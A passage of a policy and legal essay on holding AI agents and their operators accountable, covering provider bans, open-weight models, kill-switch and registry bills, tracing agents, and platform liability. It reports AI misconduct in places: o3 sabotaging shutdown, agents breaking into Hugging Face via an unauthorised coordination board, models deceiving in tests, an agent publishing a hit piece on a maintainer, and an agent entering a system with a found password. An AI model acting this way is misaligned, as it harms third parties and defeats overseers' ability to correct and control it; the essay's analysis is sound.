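Measuring usage would only partly solve this problem. Providers can count their own traffic, but someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer doesn't have to send any data to its developer. Market shares based on providers' traffic or revenue therefore overstate how concentrated the market is. Download counts don't correct this, because one copy might serve thousands of people while another is never used.

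Providers' ability to stop harm depends more on their share of wrongdoers than on their share of all users. Suppose 900 of 1,000 operators use the three big providers and 100 use open-weight models. If 50 operators are fraudsters, and 40 of them chose open-weight models to avoid monitoring, the providers serve 90% of operators but can stop only 20% of the fraudsters.

### From sign-up to ban

Suppose a fraudster rents a model to run a fake online shop, with an agent that writes the product pages and answers customers. The provider has several chances to stop the fraud.

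A model provider can start by checking whether an account's phone number or payment card matches one from an account it has already closed, though a stolen card would get past this check. Asking for an identity document would catch more fraudsters, but it would also put off honest customers. If a fraudster buys the agent from an agent maker, the provider may never see any of these details.

A provider can act against customers who break its usage policy without waiting for a court to find that someone broke the law. The policy can be quite specific. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that since 12 November, Anthropic has banned customers from using Claude to build networks of fake sites that sway search results and AI answers.

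Software then looks for breaches, but even an accurate detector can flag more innocent customers than guilty ones. If a provider has 10 million accounts and 100,000 of them run scams, a detector that flags 90% of the scam accounts and 1% of the honest ones will flag 90,000 scam accounts and 99,000 honest ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running scams | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
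| Honest | 9,900,000 | 99,000 | 9,801,000 |

More than half of the flagged accounts are honest. A person could review each account before the provider acts, but 189,000 reviews at five minutes each would take nearly nine people a year. The provider could instead make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more scams.

Reviewers also lack information. They can read what the agent told a customer but can't see whether the shop ever ships anything. A security tester hired by a company to attack its own systems may type the same requests as a criminal.

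If the provider decides that a customer broke the rules, it can refuse the request, send a warning, limit the account or close it. But if a payroll agent's maker serves 2,000 companies through one account, closing that account would cut them all off. To stop only the offender, the provider needs the agent maker either to pass on a label for each customer or to find the offender.

Finally, the provider can give its evidence to the police or warn the targets. Until someone does, the fraudster has lost an account but faces no punishment.

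Speed matters because a ban the next morning can't undo the 10,000 emails an agent sent overnight. Blocking a request before the agent acts can prevent the harm, but the software has to decide within seconds, usually without a human reviewer.

### Anthropic's 11.4 million closed accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about 63,000 a day, according to *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 on the company's transparency report. Customers filed 398,000 appeals, and 42,000 succeeded.

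Anthropic's closure of 11.4 million accounts shows that it can stop customers on a large scale, but it banned fewer people than that. One spammer may open hundreds of accounts, and a person who returns after each ban is counted again each time. A high total could therefore mean that the bans work or that people easily get around them.

The appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. Successful appeals equal 0.4% of all bans, but fewer than 4% of bans were appealed. If the people who did not appeal would have won as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. The true figure is probably much lower, because spammers have little reason to appeal. But Anthropic decides the appeals, and if it rejected some that it should have granted, the figure could be higher than the appeals suggest.

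A count of bans also doesn't show how much misuse a provider missed. If bans double in a year, misuse may have doubled, or the detector may have improved. An outside auditor could estimate the missed cases by checking a random sample of accounts the detector did not flag. If 20 out of 10,000 sampled accounts were breaking the rules, a provider with 10 million unflagged accounts would have missed about 20,000. But the auditor would also have to read the work of 9,980 customers who did nothing wrong.

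A provider also sees only the misuse of its own models. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks Anthropic's reports probably understate what the most capable attackers do, because those attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

Money is another reason to want outside checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate, from its stock market filing, that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that tighter restrictions could slow its growth. Some of those customers may have harmed nobody, since the rules also forbid things like building competing products. But the estimate suggests that strict enforcement costs Anthropic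 a noticeable amount of money, which strengthens Kraakman's case for a legal duty.

### Stopping customers without answering to anyone

Suppose 300 people have each paid the fake shop $100 by the time the provider closes its account. The ban protects later customers but does not recover the $30,000 already lost. The provider may not know who these 300 customers are, and the ban does not oblige it to tell them what happened or pay them back.

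The provider may not have to answer for its mistakes either. Suppose it wrongly bans the three-person lender that handles 20,000 applications a year. The lender then has nobody to process the roughly 55 applications that arrive each day, but it must still give refused applicants its reasons within 30 days. It can appeal, but the provider decides the appeal, and the contract may limit any damages to a few months' fees. A large bank is more likely to have negotiated advance notice or to have a second supplier ready.

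Small businesses can also lose access without being suspected of anything. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). The company may have had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the government was responding to a risk of jailbreaking, in which users get around a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic considered the risk minimal. The restrictions ended after a weeks-long dispute, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

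In that episode, one order to one company removed two models from every customer. This is good evidence that a provider can be a chokepoint, but it gives little reason to think that the power is precise. Customers could switch to other models, but a small company that had built its product around one of the two would have had to retest and readjust everything.

Providers also decide what their customers may do, including things that no law forbids. Rijo reports that the November policy lifted Anthropic's blanket ban on using Claude to target voters with personalised messages. A two-person campaign consultancy could therefore gain or lose a line of business when Anthropic revises its policy, with no vote or public hearing. It could switch providers, but there are so few large ones that it might soon run out of alternatives.

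Better monitoring would give providers still more power, because they can detect more misuse only by looking at more of what customers do. The lender's agent handles the incomes and debts of applicants who never agreed to let a model provider read about them. Deleting the records quickly would protect their privacy, but it would also remove evidence that someone might need if a rejected applicant complains six months later.

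### Open models and resold access

A customer can get around a provider's controls by running an open-weight model or by buying access through someone else's account. Resold access still goes through the provider's servers, so the provider can read the requests and close the account, but the account is in the reseller's name.

Attackers use both open models and illegally resold API access. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as attributing lower costs largely to hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Many of these frameworks began as tools for authorised security testing. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission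 in October. The agency did not publish how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers, figures that would show how much of this activity providers could still act against.

Criminals do not need much skill to find these alternatives. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground marketplaces sell jailbroken models, custom models and hacking services that use AI.

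A simple calculation shows how open models weaken bans. Suppose a spammer earns $50 a day and pays a provider $20 a day for a model. Each ban costs the spammer $60 for a new account. If accounts last L days on average, the daily profit is

50 − 20 − 60/L.

A spammer with no alternative gives up once accounts last less than two days. Suppose an open-weight model can do the same work for $25 a day, including the rented computer. The spammer would then make $25 a day in profit whatever the provider does, and so would switch to that model once accounts last less than 12 days.

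| Average life of an account | Daily profit using the provider | Best choice without an open model | Best choice with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $28 | Stay | Stay |
| 10 days | $24 | Stay | Switch to the open model |
| 1 day | −$30 | Quit | Switch to the open model |

If there were no open model, a provider could stop the spam by banning accounts after one day instead of 30. Because the spammer can switch to the open model, the faster bans cost the spammer $3 a day, and the provider can no longer see what the spammer is doing. Bans still work on people who don't know how to set up an open model, or who would earn too little using a worse model.

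### Which harms need the best models

How much these leaks matter depends on how capable a model the harm requires. Here is a rough sorting of the examples so far.

| Harm | What the model has to do | Would an open model some months behind the best be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive emails to 10,000 people | Write short messages | Yes |
| Advertisements with invented doctors | Produce pictures and text | Yes |
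| Break-ins through known weaknesses | Run existing tools patiently | Often |
| Break-ins through flaws nobody has found | Do long, original technical work | Less often, and perhaps not for long |
| Wages sent to the wrong accounts by mistake | Ordinary office work | Yes, but an honest company has no reason to avoid a provider |

MEDVi's altered photographs were online by May 2025, so the tools available then were good enough to make them. Restricting the newest models would do little to stop this kind of advertising.

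The NCSC said none of the weaknesses exploited in the attacks it had seen were new, and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* offers defensive advice, and the agency believes good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agent frameworks are also noisy and easy to detect for now. Victims who update their software can therefore do more about these attacks than a model provider can.

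Finding new flaws is harder, and the best models still have an advantage. The security and law site Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026, only about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kimi performed competitively with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks, but it was worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

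KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models have now solved the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test hacking ability. The institute had not planted a flaw in it for them to find. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports the institute's view that open models could soon match the abilities of restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

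Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that providers' guardrails won't work in the long term. By its account, few doctors become poisoners because the long training that teaches them how to poison people also teaches them ethics. AI gives people such knowledge without the training, and small open models that run on a home computer will eventually do so without any guardrails.

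That may be right about the long term, but a delay is still useful. If providers keep a new hacking ability away from criminals for six months, software makers can use that time to find and fix the flaws it would exploit. A delay helps much less against fraud, because a software update can't stop people from being fooled by a convincing fake shop.

Unlike a criminal, the careless payroll company that left an old password in its email was not hiding from anyone, and it would probably stay with a major provider for convenience. The provider and agent maker could make the agent ask before it uses a password it finds, which would reach thousands of careless customers at once. Provider control may therefore work better against accidents than against deliberate fraud, even though bans are mainly a response to deliberate misuse.

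### The FTC's demands

US regulators have begun to take advantage of how few providers there are. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirms that the subpoenas are part of an investigation the agency began in the summer.

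On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It made similar demands of people at other AI companies but did not name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

The FTC used two sets of document demands to reach the makers of two of the three model families behind nearly all of the agents in the index. The FDA, by contrast, had to write to dozens of telehealth companies one by one. Anthropic says the investigation could change how its models are designed, and such a change could affect every customer who uses them.

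The legal basis is narrower than this reach suggests. The FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices to examine incidents in which the companies' own unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively during tests. That makes providers answer for their own conduct and promises, but not for a customer's fake shop. The documents might still show how well the providers' safeguards would have caught the shop.

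In 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, because it was concerned about competition. Regulators' desire for more competition among providers may conflict with their desire to have only a few companies to supervise.

Focusing on a few companies carries political risks too. Anthropic told investors that it expected to keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. A government can put more pressure on one provider than on 500 small firms, and the provider can respond by restricting its customers.

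### The kill switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest providers to be able to stop their models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November, though Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the year.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill posted on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, would cover a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and the company offering it had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to shut the system down, cut off users' access, and suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. It would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Nextgov's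 *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* notes that the company would also have to keep forensic records, which could help investigators explain what happened.

The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) describes measures ranging from weakening a model or limiting access to switching it off. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. A provider that can suspend one pattern of use might avoid another worldwide shutdown like the one in June.

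The bill would do little about most of the harms in the table because it targets loss of control, which *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. A fraudster whose agent follows instructions has not lost control of it. The payroll agent that entered the warehouse's system comes closer, since its developer presumably did not intend that, but a $900,000 loss is far short of the catastrophic harm the bill is meant to prevent.

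The bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system that the company offers to others. The attack began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

Most open-weight models would also fall outside the bill. A company that gives a model away may never earn $500 million from it, and the bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Even a company the bill did cover could shut down only its own servers, not the copies other people had already downloaded.

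## Tracing an agent's action to a person

A model provider can close an account without knowing who is behind it, but a victim who wants compensation has to identify who is responsible. When the payroll company's agent entered the warehouse's personnel system, the warehouse could at first see only that 300 workers' bank details had changed. To trace the change to the payroll company, it would have to work backwards through other companies' records.

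### Working back from a log entry

Suppose the agent ran on a computer that its maker rented from a hosting company.

| Who holds the record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | The time of the change, the administrator's login and the visitor's internet address | Whether the visitor was a person or a program, and whose |
| Hosting company | That the agent maker was renting the computer at that address | Which of the agent maker's 2,000 customers the computer was working for |
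| Agent maker | Which customer's agent was running, and its commands | What the customer had been told about old passwords |
| Model provider | The text the agent sent and received, under the agent maker's account | The payroll company's name, unless the agent maker passed it on |

The warehouse can read only its own log. In the US, it can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the hosting company, and then the agent maker, to hand over their records. It can't seek both orders at once because it doesn't know who the agent maker is until the hosting company responds. Either company may be deleting old logs in the meantime.

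If each company has a 90% chance of still having the right record and handing it over, the warehouse gets through both steps 81% of the time. If the task had passed through ten companies, the warehouse would get through all ten steps only 35% of the time.

### How agents break the trail

An agent that works through its owner's browser looks like an ordinary visitor. Investigators may still be able to use the site's log to trace the visit to the owner's home, but they cannot tell from the log that software did the clicking.

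An action is harder to trace to a person when agents delegate to other agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up their home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and the agent that approved the change gave a name and version number that nobody will claim. Such a name is weak evidence anyway, since any program can give the same one.

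The responsible party can be easy to find even when many agents are involved. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. All of them belonged to OpenAI, so investigators could identify the responsible company without telling the agents apart. Even 17 agents would be harder to trace if each belonged to a different stranger.

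Agents that run on users' own machines leave fewer records with outside companies. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's inbox, spread in early 2026 and works this way. Its log of actions stays on the user's machine, so no agent maker has a copy. If the user also runs an open-weight model there, no model provider has a record either, and an investigator has to rely on records from the websites the agent visited and the user's internet company.

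### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

People download Matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language, about 130 million times a month. Its volunteer maintainers had received so many poor contributions from coding agents that they began requiring every contribution to involve a human who understood the code. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes one maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, on the policy.

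In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that its profile was full of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which suggested that it was running OpenClaw. Shambaugh rejected the code under the project's policy on human involvement, and his team had also reserved the task for beginners. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of "gatekeeping" (404 Media, *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*).

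In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts, Shambaugh (2026) describes what he learned about the agent's operator. With a reader's help, he used public GitHub data to show that the agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published its attack on him eight hours into that run. The regular activity was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it did not identify the operator. Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but he learned little from this because the agent was often replying to other people, so the times mostly reflected when those people were online.

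He then asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The operator eventually came forward anonymously and showed that they controlled the agent by posting on its blog. They said they had set it up as a "social experiment" to see if it could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the operator's personal files. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single provider saw everything the agent did.

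The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the negative reaction, they told it only, "you should act more professional". They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. But OpenClaw agents can rewrite these files, and the operator said they did not know when some lines had appeared, so even with the file, an investigator could not be sure who had written the instructions that mattered.

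Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had written it while posing as an AI. The last possibility is plausible. He cites an early estimate that people pretending to be agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents. Tracing an action therefore requires finding out who controlled the account and whether that person or the software chose to do the harm.

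Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. But he never publicly established who the operator was and could not verify their explanation. The attack had done some damage by then, as Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent.

He said there was "zero traceability", which is too strong. GitHub's terms require a human to set up any automated account, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does. GitHub probably also had the IP addresses used to sign in, and the model providers may have had payment details. A court could have ordered these companies to hand over the records, but few volunteers would pay for a lawsuit against a stranger who may have no money.

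### Identifying the human and identifying the AI

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to the human responsible for it. "Thick" identification picks out the AI itself, as a unit with lasting and coherent goals, so that the law can penalize it.

Some legal scholars think thin identification, which links an agent's actions to a person, is necessary but not enough. If a Walmart employee killed people, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart, because the employee could have prevented the killings most easily. Similarly, an owner cannot foresee every decision an agent makes, and watching each one would defeat the purpose of having an agent. But an agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so if it would lose them by breaking the law, an agent that plans well should avoid doing so. This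 argument does not require the agent to be conscious or afraid.

Penalties work this way only if they fall on the right AI, and it's unclear what counts as one AI. The 17 copies in the home internet example might be one agent or 17. An owner can also replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one by one until nothing of the original is left. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Some models resisted shutdown more when told that the computer held their only copy. This suggests a penalty on one copy may have little effect on a model if other copies survive.

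Thin identification would be enough for most of the harms discussed so far. MJ Rathbun's operator could have read the posts before publication or switched the agent off, so a penalty on the operator had a good chance of working. Thick identification would matter more for a payroll company that had taken every reasonable precaution. But the case for thick identification depends on agents responding to financial penalties roughly as companies do, and an agent that exists for only one task has no future budget to protect.

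### A company for agents to run

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, to provide both kinds of identification. Humans would own it and AIs would run it, and it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The idea is not entirely new, since Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations that make decisions through software.

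The owner would register the A-corp, disclose who owns it and give an AI manager a private digital key. The manager could then issue other agents tokens with limited powers, such as inspecting network settings without changing them or spending up to $100. A bank or shop would check each token against a public registry and refuse any request outside its limits. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the token to the manager's key, then to the A-corp and its owner, without needing to know how many agents had been involved.

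The A-corp would be responsible for everything an agent did with its credentials. It could not argue, as the payroll company might, that breaking into another business was outside the agent's job.

But the payroll agent entered the warehouse's system with an old password, so it would not have needed a token. Under the proposal, an action legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate. The warehouse would therefore benefit only if its system required a token from every agent, and the system would first have to recognise that a login came from an agent.

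One objection is that limited liability would protect the owners, so victims could trace an agent more easily but recover less money. Suppose the payroll company has $200,000 and puts its agent in an A-corp with $5,000. If that agent causes the $900,000 loss, the warehouse can find the A-corp immediately but collect only $5,000 from it, or 0.6% of the loss. If the payroll company itself were liable, the warehouse could collect up to $200,000, or 22%.

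Arbel and colleagues reply that the usual exceptions to limited liability would still apply to owners who were careless or put too little money into the A-corp. They argue that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps, and that making owners pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented would not deter it. They are willing to expand owners' liability if experience shows the need.

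The deterrence argument leaves out the choice of whether to use an agent at all, which also matters in Shavell's model. An owner who risks only $5,000 has little reason to give up an agent that does more damage than it is worth. The *Walkovszky* taxi case also suggests that courts will not always hold owners personally liable when their company has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring insurance or a bond for registration.

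### Who owns the company

A-corps would have to disclose more than ordinary American companies do. Someone forming a limited liability company in Delaware must name a registered agent to receive legal papers but does not have to name the owners. Similarly, when Day's lawyers looked into MEDVi, they found only its registered agent's address.

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to change this. It required most small companies to tell FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, who owned or controlled them. Unlike most laws with size thresholds, it exempted large companies, defined as those with more than 20 full-time US employees, more than $5 million in sales and an American office. A two-person company with MEDVi's sales would normally have had to report.

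In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners, leaving the requirement only for certain foreign companies. Arbel and colleagues found that this was still the case in January 2026. FinCEN's register was never open to the public, so it would have helped the police more than the warehouse. But without American companies' owners in the register, an investigator who traces an agent to an American company may have to start a new search to find the owner.

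Disclosure in Europe can be broader, but it is also controversial. Britain publishes the names of people with significant control over companies, and in November 2025 it began requiring them to verify their identities. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that giving the general public access to ownership registers violated owners' right to privacy.

### Identifiers already in use

Much of the technology for identifying agents already exists. Websites prove their identity to browsers with digital certificates, and companies use tokens they can cancel to give outside software limited access to accounts. Arbel and colleagues would build the A-corp registry on similar methods.

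Some agents already sign their web requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, attaches a digital signature that lets a site confirm that a request came from OpenAI's service. The signature does not identify the customer who gave the instructions, but the site's operator can ask OpenAI. An earlier proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), would go further by giving each running copy of an AI its own identifier, linked to information about the system.

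An identifier helps accountability only if someone has checked the name behind it. GitHub's rule, for example, required crabby-rathbun's operator to take responsibility but not to prove who they were.

### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. It would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to develop standards for finding, verifying and controlling agents. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, says organisations should keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one without relying on the vendor's word, and be able to cut off an agent's access at any time.

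Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* adds that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs. NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Such monitoring might have alerted the warehouse to a strange program using its administrator's login, but a small warehouse with no federal contracts would have little reason to install it. Some of the bill's supporters, including the security company Palo Alto Networks, could profit from selling tools that meet the standards.

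Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026 and now before the Senate Commerce Committee, would create a registry. The bill would let people have agents act for them on large online platforms if the agent's provider had registered with the FTC. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the list as a way to establish human ownership of agents.

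The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers. Agents would have to keep real-time records of what they did for a user. They could pass work to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and that agent would have the same duties. These rules would preserve much of the trail that disappears in the home internet example.

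The records would be for the user, though. The draft gives people harmed by an agent no right to see them, and it lets users order an agent to delete them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also does not address agents that control a user's browser and appear to be the user. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the bill as a consumer protection measure for online commerce, which may explain why it does little for strangers like Shambaugh.

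### Costs to honest users

Registration would affect people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a worker who uses an agent to publish evidence against an employer. Arbel and colleagues compare their system to a credit card. A shop checks that the card is valid, while the bank keeps the customer's identity private unless a legal process requires disclosure. But they also want A-corps to disclose their owners and record changes of ownership publicly. If anyone can look up the owner, people could identify them without going through a legal process.

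The Matplotlib case shows why naming operators publicly can be dangerous. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic group but withheld them to avoid starting a witch hunt. A registry could keep names sealed until a court ordered their release. That would protect operators from angry strangers but bring back some of the legal costs that make tracing difficult for victims.

Registration also takes the same amount of work however many customers a provider has. If it takes five hours, an agent maker with 2,000 customers will hardly notice, but someone who runs one agent to fix bugs in free software might give up. Warner's draft counts people who operate an agent only for themselves as providers, so they would have to register before using it on a covered platform. The draft would let the FTC accept a provider's own statements at registration, which would limit the work.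 The FTC or a certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. If agents could start work before that evaluation, a fraudster might operate under a false name for six months.

### Operators who will not register

Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. A careful business may refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to refuse. Some buyers and sellers also prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to register before taking significant actions, and to require businesses to check that they have. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused.

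Agent registration would work best where unregistered agents stand out. A car without a number plate is easy to spot, but an unregistered agent in a browser can look like a person. Arbel and colleagues say that humans acting for themselves would face no new identity checks. But a website that has to turn away unregistered agents needs a way to tell them from humans, and may end up asking everyone for proof.

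A lighter registration law would cover only high-risk activities such as finance and healthcare, where many businesses already verify their customers. It would not have applied to the agent MJ Rathbun. A hobbyist like the agent's operator, who seems to have been more careless than criminal, might obey a registration law. But a determined fraudster could pay someone else to register, and the registration would then identify a person who has little money and may know nothing about the fraud.

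## Liability of marketplaces, payment firms and other platforms

When a small operator has vanished or has no money, its victims may still be able to find the marketplace that listed its goods, the site that ran its advertisements or the company that processed its payments. US law protects these platforms from most claims over what their users post. EU law protects them only while they don't know that something is illegal, and requires marketplaces to check who their sellers are.

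### Section 230 and the Digital Services Act

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a customer writes on a forum that the furniture sellers are thieves, the sellers can sue the customer for defamation but not the forum, even if the forum ignored their complaints. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) adds that another part of the section protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, and that a federal court has applied this protection to moderation by AI. Exceptions to Section 230 include federal crimes and intellectual property claims.

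An agent's output may fall outside this protection because anyone who helps create information, even in part, counts as its provider. A company whose model wrote a false sentence can't easily blame someone else for it. An agent's actions are even less likely to be protected. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), a federal appeals court let a city bar rental sites from processing bookings for unregistered homes, because processing a booking is not publishing. By the same reasoning, a company whose agent changed 300 workers' bank details would have trouble arguing that it had only published information.

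The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. A service that stores users' material can be liable for illegal material only if it knows about it and fails to act promptly. Anyone can report illegal material, and the service must decide what to do, give reasons to users whose material it restricts, and let them appeal. It must also suspend users who keep posting obviously illegal material, but the Act does not require it to monitor all the material it stores.

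Before a business can sell to EU consumers through an online marketplace, the marketplace must collect its name, address, identity document and payment account details, and make its best efforts to check them. The marketplace deletes these details six months after the seller leaves, which may be too soon for a customer whose purchase fails later. Marketplaces with fewer than 50 staff are generally exempt if their turnover or balance sheet is at most €10 million. Three people using AI agents could therefore run a busy marketplace without having to verify its sellers.

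The American equivalent is narrower. Since June 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act has required marketplaces to verify sellers who make at least 200 sales worth at least $5,000 in total within 12 months. A fraudster could try to stay below those limits by opening several accounts.

### Amazon and the sellers who disappeared

In December 2014 Heather Oberdorf bought a dog collar on Amazon from a seller called The Furry Gang. The following month a ring on the collar broke while she was walking her dog, and the lead sprang back and permanently blinded her left eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find anyone from The Furry Gang.

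A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that Amazon was itself a seller under Pennsylvania law and therefore strictly liable for defective goods. Section 230 blocked only the claim that Amazon should have warned the plaintiff (Justia, *Oberdorf v. Amazon.com Inc*, 2019). The dissenting judge objected to making Amazon liable just because it could pay. The majority answered that Amazon let sellers hide from lawsuits by not checking whether anyone could sue them (Tushnet's blog, *Oberdorf v. Amazon.com Inc*, 2019).

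Amazon's contracts already required sellers to cover its losses, but the judges thought this gave Amazon too little reason to keep track of its sellers, according to *The Cost of Business*. They also suggested that Amazon could charge riskier sellers higher commissions. That August, however, the court withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case. The parties settled in 2020, before Pennsylvania's highest court could decide whether Amazon was a seller.

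Courts in other states have disagreed with each other about the same question.

| Case | Product and injury | What became of the seller | Was Amazon liable as a seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Oberdorf* (Pennsylvania law, 2019) | Dog collar, blinded eye | Nobody could find it | Yes, but the court withdrew the ruling |
| *Bolger* (California, 2020) | Laptop battery, severe burns | It did not appear in court | Yes |
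| *McMillan* (Texas, 2021) | Remote control, a toddler swallowed its battery | It did not appear in court | No |

In both the California and Texas cases, Amazon had stored the product in its warehouse, taken the payment and shipped the order. The California court thought this put Amazon in the chain of distribution, but the Texas court held that a company that never owned the product had not sold it. Ohio's highest court also ruled for Amazon in 2020, in a case about an 18-year-old who died after taking caffeine powder.

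None of the three victims in the table could get an answer from the seller. Customers who can recover from a seller have less reason to sue Amazon, so these cases don't show that most sellers are unreachable. In 2021 Amazon voluntarily began paying valid claims under $1,000 for injury or damage from defective products, which it said made up more than 80% of cases. When a seller does not respond to a larger claim, Amazon decides whether to pay it.

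### The safety commission's order

In July 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission ruled unanimously that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 dangerous products that it had stored and shipped for other sellers. They included carbon monoxide detectors that didn't work properly and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules. A distributor has recall duties under federal safety law, so the commission could deal with one company instead of pursuing every seller.

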